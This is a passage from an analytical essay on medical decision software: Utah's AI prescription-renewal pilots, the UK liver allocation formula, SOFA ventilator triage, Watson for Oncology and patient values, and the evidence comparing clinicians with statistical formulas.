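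The chatbot next asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, lab tests, and other drugs or supplements that could interact with the pills. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. In January, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal.

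The signed list contained 192 medicines, from vitamins to blood thinners. The state has since removed two: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids and ADHD stimulants, along with injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

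The last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to it. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

Doctors become less involved over three phases. Two other companies in Utah have similar arrangements. Legion Health also renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's software chooses first-time treatments for acne.

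| Doctors review | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 renewals in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| A sample each month | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |

Doctronic's signed agreement required advance review for only the first 250 patients in total. The state later changed this to the first 250 renewals in each medication group, so safe renewals of allergy pills don't count toward ending advance review of blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last class can move to the second phase. The office must also approve each move.

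### What the pharmacy record leaves out

A record of filled prescriptions doesn't show what has happened to the patient since she collected them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor's full record might also show falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a bad reaction after a single dose. A hospital may have stopped the drug last month while the old prescription still looks active. The chatbot asks about many of these things, but the patient may not know the answer or think it worth mentioning.

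The office concedes that this kind of information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but says that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, telehealth doctors often prescribe without earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without contacting the prescriber.

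This is a fair reply to anyone who compares Doctronic with an ideal doctor, but it is weaker for a service that may renew a drug for 90 days. The office also acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors see their patients in person. It decided not to require access to the full record, and instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse.

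### The 99.2% figure

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company itself released the study in July 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and its founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among the authors.

The same study found that the software and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in only 81% of cases. They disagreed on the diagnosis in about 95 visits but on the treatment in only four, so in at least 91 visits different diagnoses led to plans that counted as matching. This can easily happen in urgent care, where a cold and mild flu may both call for rest and fluids, so a match on treatment was easy to achieve.

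Agreement with doctors is weak evidence, as the Watson studies showed, and here it was measured on a different task. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what a new complaint is. At a renewal, the diagnosis is usually known, and the clinician has to check whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless. The 99.2% figure does not measure how often the software stops a renewal that should be refused, which would require a test with many such patients.

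### The first five months of renewals

The pilot's own results are more useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

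This works out to about 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor questioned 65 of them, and neither doctor supported about 22. In the later phases, those 22 renewals would go to the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them. They were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may only have wanted a recent blood test. But the 97% figure favors the system, because a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, as in the Manipal study of Watson.

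The software sent the other 280 requests to a doctor, who judged about 87 of those referrals too cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That amounts to moving a decision threshold, which would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. A more basic problem is that they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the chatbot missed a patient's pregnancy, the doctor checking its work would probably miss it too. Only following patients afterwards, or comparing the chatbot's findings with full medical records, would expose such errors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the state has started an independent evaluation and that doctors agreed with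 the software as often as they agreed with one another.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Because a doctor had approved every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the software and a doctor working together, but it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

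The 250 reviewed renewals are also a small sample for ruling out rare disasters. If one renewal in 84 contained a dangerous error, doctors would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding none in 250. If they reviewed another 1,000 and again found none, they could rule out an error rate above about one in 400 with the same confidence.

Doctronic's agreement does not set a pass mark either, though it lists the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark. Legion must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first mark, but the two companies may not count agreement in the same way.

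### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), eight physicians and three physician assistants, called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the program only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including a check for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

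Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may, for example, mention a headache or a rash, and that the clinician has to decide whether the drug is causing it.

The licensing division and the AI office refused the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Their main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the normal standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office could cancel the pilot at any time.

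This addresses the worry about patients using the service in April, but not the board's objection to the later phases, in which the physician reviews renewals afterwards or not at all. The officials replied that Doctronic would first have to show consistent safety, but without a numerical standard it is hard to know what would meet that requirement.

The board got some of what it wanted. It now has a working group that meets with the AI office, and the office took up several board members' concerns in its May memorandum. For blood thinners, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and sending any "yes" to a physician. It also wanted a first renewal of 30 days, current laboratory results on file, and a physician visit at about 90 days. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back much of the doctor's work the pilot was supposed to save.

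Doctronic founder Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" in choosing the drugs. Fellow founder Oskowitz went much further in January, calling the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" because it makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. No published data support that claim. A longer list of questions may well catch interactions that a hurried doctor misses, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients renewing in the usual way.

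National medical groups have sided more with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned in January that AI without physician input poses serious risks. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by the autumn he was arguing that AI practicing medicine by itself must meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubted it could. Doctors have a financial interest in who may prescribe, but the missing evidence is still a problem.

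### The argument from access

Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who can't reach a doctor may stop taking a drug that prevents a stroke. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, according to figures the state cites, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least part of the county.

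Supporters also cite an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines. That figure covers every reason for not taking them, including side effects and forgetting. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths. But he includes people who can't afford the medicine, and a cheap renewal does little for them.

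As with eye screening, the case for automated renewal is strongest for people who would otherwise get no care. But patients without a regular doctor are also the most likely to have an undetected problem and no recent tests, so the software has the least information about them.

The first phase already offers these patients an online renewal at any hour, with a doctor approving it. Removing the doctor would mainly save the doctor's time and perhaps reduce delays. Those savings could matter a great deal if millions of people used the service, but they are a weak reason to hurry in a small pilot.

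### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). It had not done so by October, when the agreement's first year ended. According to the office's FAQ, the agreement does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it.

Utah has also gone beyond refills. On October 5, Nolla began offering first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Its app analyzes photographs of the patient's face, scores the acne and selects a treatment. It decides more than Doctronic's software does, because it assesses the disease as well as choosing the drug, but the likely harms are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The state has also approved August AI, another refill service,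 and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic-floor therapy. It asked the licensing board for help with about 40 more proposals.

Other states have shown interest. Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, though the reports mention no approvals. Pavelle says Texas and Wyoming have waiver programs like Utah's.

### State licenses and federal device rules

Utah can waive its own licensing law, but it can't waive the federal law on medical devices, which the FDA enforces. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from this definition. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

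1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

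In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its reading of the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a professional a single recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It kept the rules for software that supports time-critical decisions, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to examine the reasoning. Software that advises patients directly also remains outside the exemption.

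Doctronic probably meets the first two criteria. A photograph of a pill bottle is not a medical image, and the software works from prescription records and the patient's answers. A routine renewal is not time-critical either.

Whether the software meets the third and fourth criteria depends on the phase. At present it gives a recommendation to a doctor, who can review the answers behind it before approving. It gives a single recommendation, to renew the same drug at the same dose, so it may benefit from the new guidance when that is the only appropriate choice. But a doctor could often reasonably change the dose or try another drug.

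Once the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, there is little case for an exemption. The software is then issuing an order, and a doctor who reviews it a week later did not make the decision. The pharmacist is also a health professional, but receives a prescription to fill rather than advice on whether the patient should have one.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. It may still fall under federal law, since the FDA treats IDx-DR as a device even though that eye-screening program also does a doctor's work. The executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January the agency declined to comment and described the matter as outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill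 prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or might later require the company to comply.

No federal regulator has yet tested the software's safety, and the state is collecting the evidence while patients use it. For the longer term, Utah officials are considering a model closer to a doctor's career, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency". The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in Congress in January 2025, a year before Utah's announcement, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

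## Formulas that allocate livers and ventilators, and whose values they apply

No other patient loses anything when software in Utah renews a prescription, but a donated liver usually goes to one adult while everyone else on the waiting list keeps waiting. About 700 people are on the United Kingdom's list, and 69 died in a single year before getting a liver, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Since March 2018, a formula has ranked most adults waiting for livers from brain-dead donors.

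### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, a donated liver in the United Kingdom went first to the transplant center in the donor's zone, where doctors chose a patient mainly by need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The scheme that replaced this system ranks patients nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it, expected it to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

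When a liver becomes available, software makes two estimates for each compatible patient: survival over the next five years with this particular liver, and survival over the same five years without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between them:

Transplant Benefit Score = survival with this liver − survival on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score is offered the liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the recipient. Each of its two survival estimates is the average time a patient would live during a five-year period, so neither can exceed five years, however long the patient might live afterwards.

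The underlying method is ordinary regression, and one reader of the essay objected to calling it AI. The label makes little difference to patients, since a computer ranks them either way.

The scheme also randomly assigns about one in ten of the livers that reach the non-urgent adult stage to a separate queue for people with less common problems, such as unbearable itching. That queue ranks patients by waiting time alone. Somebody had to choose the one-in-ten share, because survival data could not determine it.

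### An older patient ahead of a younger one

Take two invented patients who both match the same liver.

| Expected years of life | Woman aged 28 | Man aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| **Transplant Benefit Score** | **1.2** | **3.0** |
| Whole life, with transplant | 40 | 14 |
| Whole life, without | 6 | 2 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **34** | **12** |

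The man gets the liver, although the woman would gain almost three times as many years from it. The formula counts only the first five years, and most of her gain would come later.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that the limit also puts estimated survival with a transplant near 4.5 years for almost everyone, because about 85% of patients survive five years after the operation. The score is then roughly 4.5 minus the patient's expected years of survival without a transplant. In practice it mostly measures need, although its designers had promoted it as also accounting for survival after the operation.

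The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

My invented example would be unfair to the scheme if it assumed that this liver was the woman's only chance. If she can safely wait a year for another liver and the man can't, giving him this one may save them both. She would then lose a year of health rather than 34 years of life. *National liver offering scheme at 5 years*, a conference abstract, gives this defence some support. It reports waiting-list mortality of 5% among patients under 25 and 11% among those aged 50 or over. NHS Blood and Transplant has told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives.

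The defence depends on younger patients moving up the list when they become gravely ill, and there is evidence that many don't. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, quotes a 2024 modelling study in which the predicted benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the list, exceeded that for many younger patients with severe disease. A ranking based on need should produce that result only if the formula badly overestimates how long sick young people can wait, or if they really do survive much better than their blood tests suggest.

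Death rates also don't measure what happens to people while they wait. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to BBC News. One patient's transplant at 27 counts as a success in the mortality figures, but the patient told PSC Support they had made a plan to die if life on the list got any worse.

The evidence that the scheme saves lives is reasonable but not decisive. Allen and colleagues report fewer deaths on the waiting list and no harm to survival after transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports more mixed results. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the pandemic disrupted several of the later years. Narayanan and colleagues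 suspect that some of the benefit came from sharing livers nationally, which the service could have done with a different score.

### Patients with cancer

The original formula also made a plainer mistake by predicting that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticized the results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet. For about the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

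This probably happened because the developers built separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. The cancer group may have been younger or healthier in other ways. It was also small, as NHS Blood and Transplant had used 660 registrations for cancer and 3,859 for chronic liver disease. Each formula could look sensible by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

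In a published reply, defenders of the score argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. Both points may be true, and either could justify ranking some of these patients lower, but neither explains why a patient with cancer should be predicted to live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Over the scheme's first five years, 13% of the 931 cancer patients waiting for a first transplant died or became too ill for one, the highest rate of any disease group.

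The service updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being in hospital from the formulas for patients without cancer. It kept the five-year limit.

### What surgeons can still decide

Doctors can't move a patient up the ranking, and no clinician reviews it before the offer goes out, so this part of the decision is more automated than anything Watson for Oncology did. The patient at the center of the Financial Times investigation, a 31-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident and then found that she couldn't appeal it.

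Surgeons can decline a liver if they judge that it doesn't suit the patient, and the offer then passes to the next person. They evidently do this often, because 69 patients received 11 or more offers in seven and a half years, and one received 34. Transplant centers also choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in that period. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's later response to an official review, calls this route a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can use it to help people the formula ranks low.

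According to that response, a draft of the review recommended basing priority on need, including quality of life, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended an immediate appeals process and a public calculator for the score. The charity complained that changes agreed earlier had waited more than five years to be implemented. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December 2025 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had written to The Lancet, would help lead its implementation. The redesign had therefore begun by 2026, but patients were still waiting under the old score.

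Britain's rule for hearts changed faster once the NHS decided to act. Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the NHS announced much higher priority for children, starting the following week. The change followed pressure from doctors and families. It required deciding how much priority children should have, which better predictions would not have settled.

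### Ventilators and the SOFA score

Plans for rationing ventilators in a pandemic used a simpler formula, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives up to four points each for failure of the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain, and a higher total means a higher predicted risk of death. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, patients with a total above 11 had the lowest priority, while those with low scores or a single failing organ had the highest. Staff would score patients again after two days and after five, and could take the ventilator from someone who was not improving if a patient with higher priority needed it. The state did not put the plan into force in 2020.

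That was probably fortunate, because the SOFA score predicted survival poorly in the patients it would have ranked. Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator. Its AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and age alone did better at 0.66. A plan based on SOFA would have looked objective but identified likely survivors only slightly better than a lottery.

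SOFA's errors also differed by race. Ashana and colleagues (2021) applied the score to more than 110,000 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulated rationing plan, it wrongly excluded about 9% of Black patients from the highest priority group. One plausible reason is that the score includes creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, also raises creatinine, so a patient can get points for a condition she has had for years.

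### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Suppose a score predicts that 100 patients will die even with a ventilator, and a hospital withholds ventilators from all of them. All 100 die, and the predictions look perfect in the records. If 20 of them would have lived on a ventilator, nobody can tell from those records, because none of them received one. Developers who train the next version on the same records will produce a score that predicts death for all such patients, and doctors will have even more reason to withhold treatment.

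The problem is older than computers. Doctors often withdraw life support from patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, and the deaths that follow appear to confirm the signs the doctors relied on.

Treatment can also distort the records in the opposite direction. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did do well, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Using the model to send them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive.

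The only direct way to find the mistakes is to treat some patients despite the prediction. Researchers can hide the score from the treating doctors, as the Leeds team did with its abdominal pain program, or a hospital can agree to wait a fixed number of days before withdrawing care. Either may prolong the suffering of people who will die anyway, and in a shortage another patient needs the ventilator. Researchers should therefore test a rationing score before a shortage, on patients who all receive ventilators.

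### Watson, survival and what patients want

Cancer drugs are not usually scarce in the way livers are, so patients don't have to compete for them. The philosopher Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that Watson for Oncology could still impose a value on patients, and she saw a risk that "doctor knows best" would return as "computer knows best". In a passage quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), she describes the treatments in Watson's green, yellow and red lists as ranked by "disease-free survival". Some patients would accept a shorter life for less nausea or a few more months of living independently, but the ranking puts survival first before they have said what they prefer.

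Her description of the ranking is doubtful, since Watson evidently learned it from the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. But her argument still holds, because the ranking then contains those doctors' judgements about how much discomfort a longer life is worth, and the patient can't see these judgements and may not share them.

Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decision-making, because Watson only ranks treatments and the doctor and patient remain free to choose another. He also thought she had overlooked the possibility that software with enough data could fit treatment to the individual better than a general guideline does.

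Di Nucci and colleagues later took the first point further. They acknowledge that hospitals could use the same program as anything from a minor source of advice to the effective decision-maker. They distinguish strategic delegation, where the machine does the job better, from economic delegation, where it saves time and money. They argue that only a strategic reason could justify handing over the choice of a cancer treatment, because patients want the best recommendation. IBM's figures did not provide such a reason, since a program that agrees with doctors can at most save them time.

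I think Di Nucci is right about who has the authority, but this only partly answers McDougall. Patients can't choose an option they never hear about, and a doctor who sees one treatment in green may not spend long on the others. The non-specialists in the New Jersey study often switched to a treatment on Watson's list. More data doesn't solve the problem either, because it could improve predictions of how long a patient would live on each drug but wouldn't show how much an extra month would be worth to her.

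### Letting patients set the weights

McDougall's remedy was to design software whose ranking changes with the patient's values. Suppose one treatment gives an average of 20 months of life, 8 of them free of severe side effects. A gentler one gives 15 months, 13 of them free of severe side effects. Let a good month count as 1 and a month with severe side effects count as q, a number the patient chooses. The totals are:

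Stronger treatment: 8 + 12q

Gentler treatment: 13 + 2q

The stronger treatment ranks first when q is above 0.5. Ranking treatments by survival in effect sets q at 1, and many patients would be surprised to learn that someone had chosen a value for them.

People don't have such numbers in mind, and their answers may change once treatment starts. But the patient in this example only has to say whether a bad month is worth more or less than half a good one. If she can't decide, she and her doctor at least know which question matters, and they can ask it again after the first round of treatment.

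Patients need the same information to give consent. If a list ranks treatments by survival, a woman who agrees to the first one because she thinks it is simply the best has not really agreed to trade comfort for survival. She needs to know how the list ranks treatments and which one would come first under a different priority.

This remedy can't work for livers. If each person on the waiting list could set the weights, everyone could choose weights that put themselves first. The weights have to be the same for everyone, so the people affected can only have a say in them as a group. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the British scheme didn't give them enough of one. They accept that maximizing total benefit may be a reasonable aim, but they want the public to make that choice, and they suspect that institutions often adopt this aim because it is easy to calculate. Many patients thought it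 unfair that people born with liver disease waited behind people whose drinking had caused theirs. No committee would want to decide how many points a drinker should lose. Leaving drinking out is also a moral choice, and I think a defensible one, but a formula makes it easy to leave such things out without anyone having to defend doing so.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

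Some patients can't state their values. Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, cite estimates that more than a third of elderly and psychiatric hospital patients lack the capacity to make decisions about their care. Relatives or other surrogates usually decide for them but misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, typically by assuming that the patient wants what they themselves would want.

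Lamanna and Byrne propose an "autonomy algorithm" that would estimate how likely a patient is to agree to a treatment. It would learn from the medical records of people who faced similar decisions and could express a choice, and it might also use social media. For example, it would rate a woman who had "liked" an organization that campaigns for assisted dying as more likely to prefer comfort over life-prolonging treatment.

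Lamanna and Byrne had not built the program, so its accuracy is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from studies of a very crude method, which assumes that each patient wants what most patients want. It predicted patients' wishes as well as surrogates did. Lamanna and Byrne infer that a method using even a few personal details should predict them better than surrogates do.

That may be right on average, but an average doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A rule that assumes everyone would refuse is right for the 70 and wrong for all 30 who would want it. Surrogates who were right 70% of the time in both groups would also be right for 70 patients in total, but these would include 21 of the 30. A better algorithm would concentrate its errors less than this crude rule does, though people with unusual wishes would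 still be the hardest to predict, and they are also the ones who most need somebody who knows them.

Past choices also don't always show what patients wanted. In one study of prostate cancer, the strongest predictor of a man's treatment was the kind of specialist he saw. Surgeons' patients tended to choose surgery, and radiation specialists' patients tended to choose radiation. A program trained on those records would report the doctor's influence as the patient's preference. Lamanna and Byrne raise this problem themselves and ask doctors to examine the output critically.

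Their leading example has a further problem that they don't mention. It involves a patient who has lost her speech to brain cancer and might regain it through risky surgery. The program would learn from similar patients who could still communicate. But those patients were not choosing whether to get their speech back, and losing it may change how much risk a person will accept.

An estimate could still help a daughter decide whether to end her mother's life support. It might make her notice that she was describing her own wishes rather than her mother's, or reassure her that many people like her mother had made the same choice. Lamanna and Byrne want it used only as an aid of this kind. They think that making a decision is part of being treated as a person, and that routinely deferring to the output would be dehumanizing.

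### A program for advice on ethical dilemmas

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that goes beyond predicting preferences and advises whether a treatment is ethically right. It is based on the principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which many hospital ethicists use: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's choices and be just.

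Staff, with the patient if possible, answer 20 questions about the case. These include whether the patient is an adult, whether she can make her own decisions, and how the treatment would affect the length and quality of her life. The program represents each answer as a point in a network of 21 points and 54 weighted links. Being an adult with full capacity, for example, raises the value of the point for autonomy, which strengthens the case for following the patient's wishes. The program repeatedly passes values along the links until the values settle. It then gives a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor).

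The weights come from training on earlier cases. The software starts with many random sets of weights and keeps those whose recommendations are closest to the answers supplied with the cases. It combines these sets, makes occasional random changes and repeats the process.

Meier and colleagues call the first results promising. But in this training, a recommendation counts as good if it is close to an answer that people supplied. This is concordance again, and the reference standard is weaker than in most of medicine, because no test can show that an ethicist was wrong to override a refusal of treatment the way a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong about a tumour.

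One objection is that philosophers have never agreed on a moral theory, so nobody is entitled to program one. Meier and colleagues reply that hospital ethicists face the same disagreement and still have to give advice, so they work with principles that people of different views can accept. This is a good reply, but the team also chose these principles because they translate easily into numbers, and they may leave out moral considerations that are harder to quantify.

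Another objection is that 20 answers can't describe a person's situation. The team acknowledges a trade-off, since a longer form would take so much time that the program would be of little benefit to staff. They also chose a method that is easier to inspect than a large neural network. Each point in the program's network has a name, so an ethicist can see how heavily it weighs autonomy and object if the weight seems wrong.

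The more serious weakness is that staff must settle many of the hardest questions before the program starts. When a frightened, confused patient refuses surgery, the dispute is often entirely about whether the patient has the capacity to refuse, and METHAD takes that answer as an input. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study in which health professionals failed to recognize incapacity in 42% of cases. Quality of life, another input, is also hard to judge for someone else, because people without a disability tend to underestimate how good life is for people with one.

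The pilot version also omits justice, the principle that governs how to share scarce treatment. METHAD can therefore assess whether a transplant would be right for the 28-year-old woman or the 62-year-old man, and would quite possibly recommend both, but it cannot determine which of them should get the liver.

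## Whether greater accuracy justifies handing over the decision

No degree of accuracy can settle which of two patients should get a liver, because that is a question of fairness. Whether a woman has diabetic eye disease is a question of fact, and software may answer it better than her doctor does. Supporters of delegation conclude that the software should then decide. Their argument has three premises:

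1. Medical decisions should put the patient's interest first.
2. The more accurate decider serves that interest better.
3. In some tasks, a machine is more accurate than the available doctor.

In those tasks, therefore, the machine should decide.

The second premise needs a correction, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a program recognized ten more colds than a doctor but missed one more torn artery, it would be right more often, but more patients would die. Supporters can accept this and weigh each error by the harm it does. The premise also applies only where there is a right answer, so it doesn't cover questions such as how much nausea an extra month of life is worth.

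### Clinicians against formulas

The evidence for the third premise is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person from a set of facts. A clinician can think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, or somebody can put them into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. The formula did at least as well in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

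In an early medical example from 1941, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment, and a researcher named Wittman made separate predictions using a 30-item scale based on each patient's history and examination. The scale was right for about 81% of the patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Wittman had not tuned the scale to these patients, and many of its items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. People still had to observe the patients, and the scale's advantage was in how it combined their observations.

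Grove and Meehl then reported on 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior, including diagnoses, treatment results, parole violations and business failures. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which gives the full analysis, found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians with more training or experience did hardly any better against the formulas.

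Consistency explains much of this. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality questionnaire to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that reproduced the weight they usually gave to each part of the questionnaire. Each of the 29 equations predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on. The equations contained no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

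Grove and Meehl conclude that using the less accurate method for serious decisions is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar complaint about medicine today in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writing that professionals routinely overestimate how well they make such predictions and undervalue statistical methods.

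The evidence gives limited support for current software. In nearly half the studies the formula only matched the clinicians, and Grove and Meehl thought it fair to score these results for the formula because it usually costs less. Lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to use a formula, but it doesn't show that patients get better decisions. The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm ranged from fairly useful to nearly worthless across nine hospitals, which suggests that Grove and Meehl were too optimistic in thinking that a formula with a clear advantage would usually keep it in another clinic. Their advice to count a formula's hits and misses locally is still sound, and they point out that a trainee or clerk could do it.

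The old results apply even less well to language models. Grove and Meehl defined "mechanical" prediction as a procedure that always gives the same output for the same input, but chatbots often give different outputs. In the Oxford trial, two very similar descriptions of a brain hemorrhage got opposite advice. A language model may beat doctors because it draws on far more medical knowledge than any of them, but it does not automatically have the consistency that made simple formulas successful.

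### When there is no doctor

Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, defends medical AI in her book *Dr. Bot* (2025) by comparing it with the care people actually get. She argues that doctors are tired, biased and short of time, and that many patients can't see one at all. For those patients, software can be worth using even if it is no better than a doctor.

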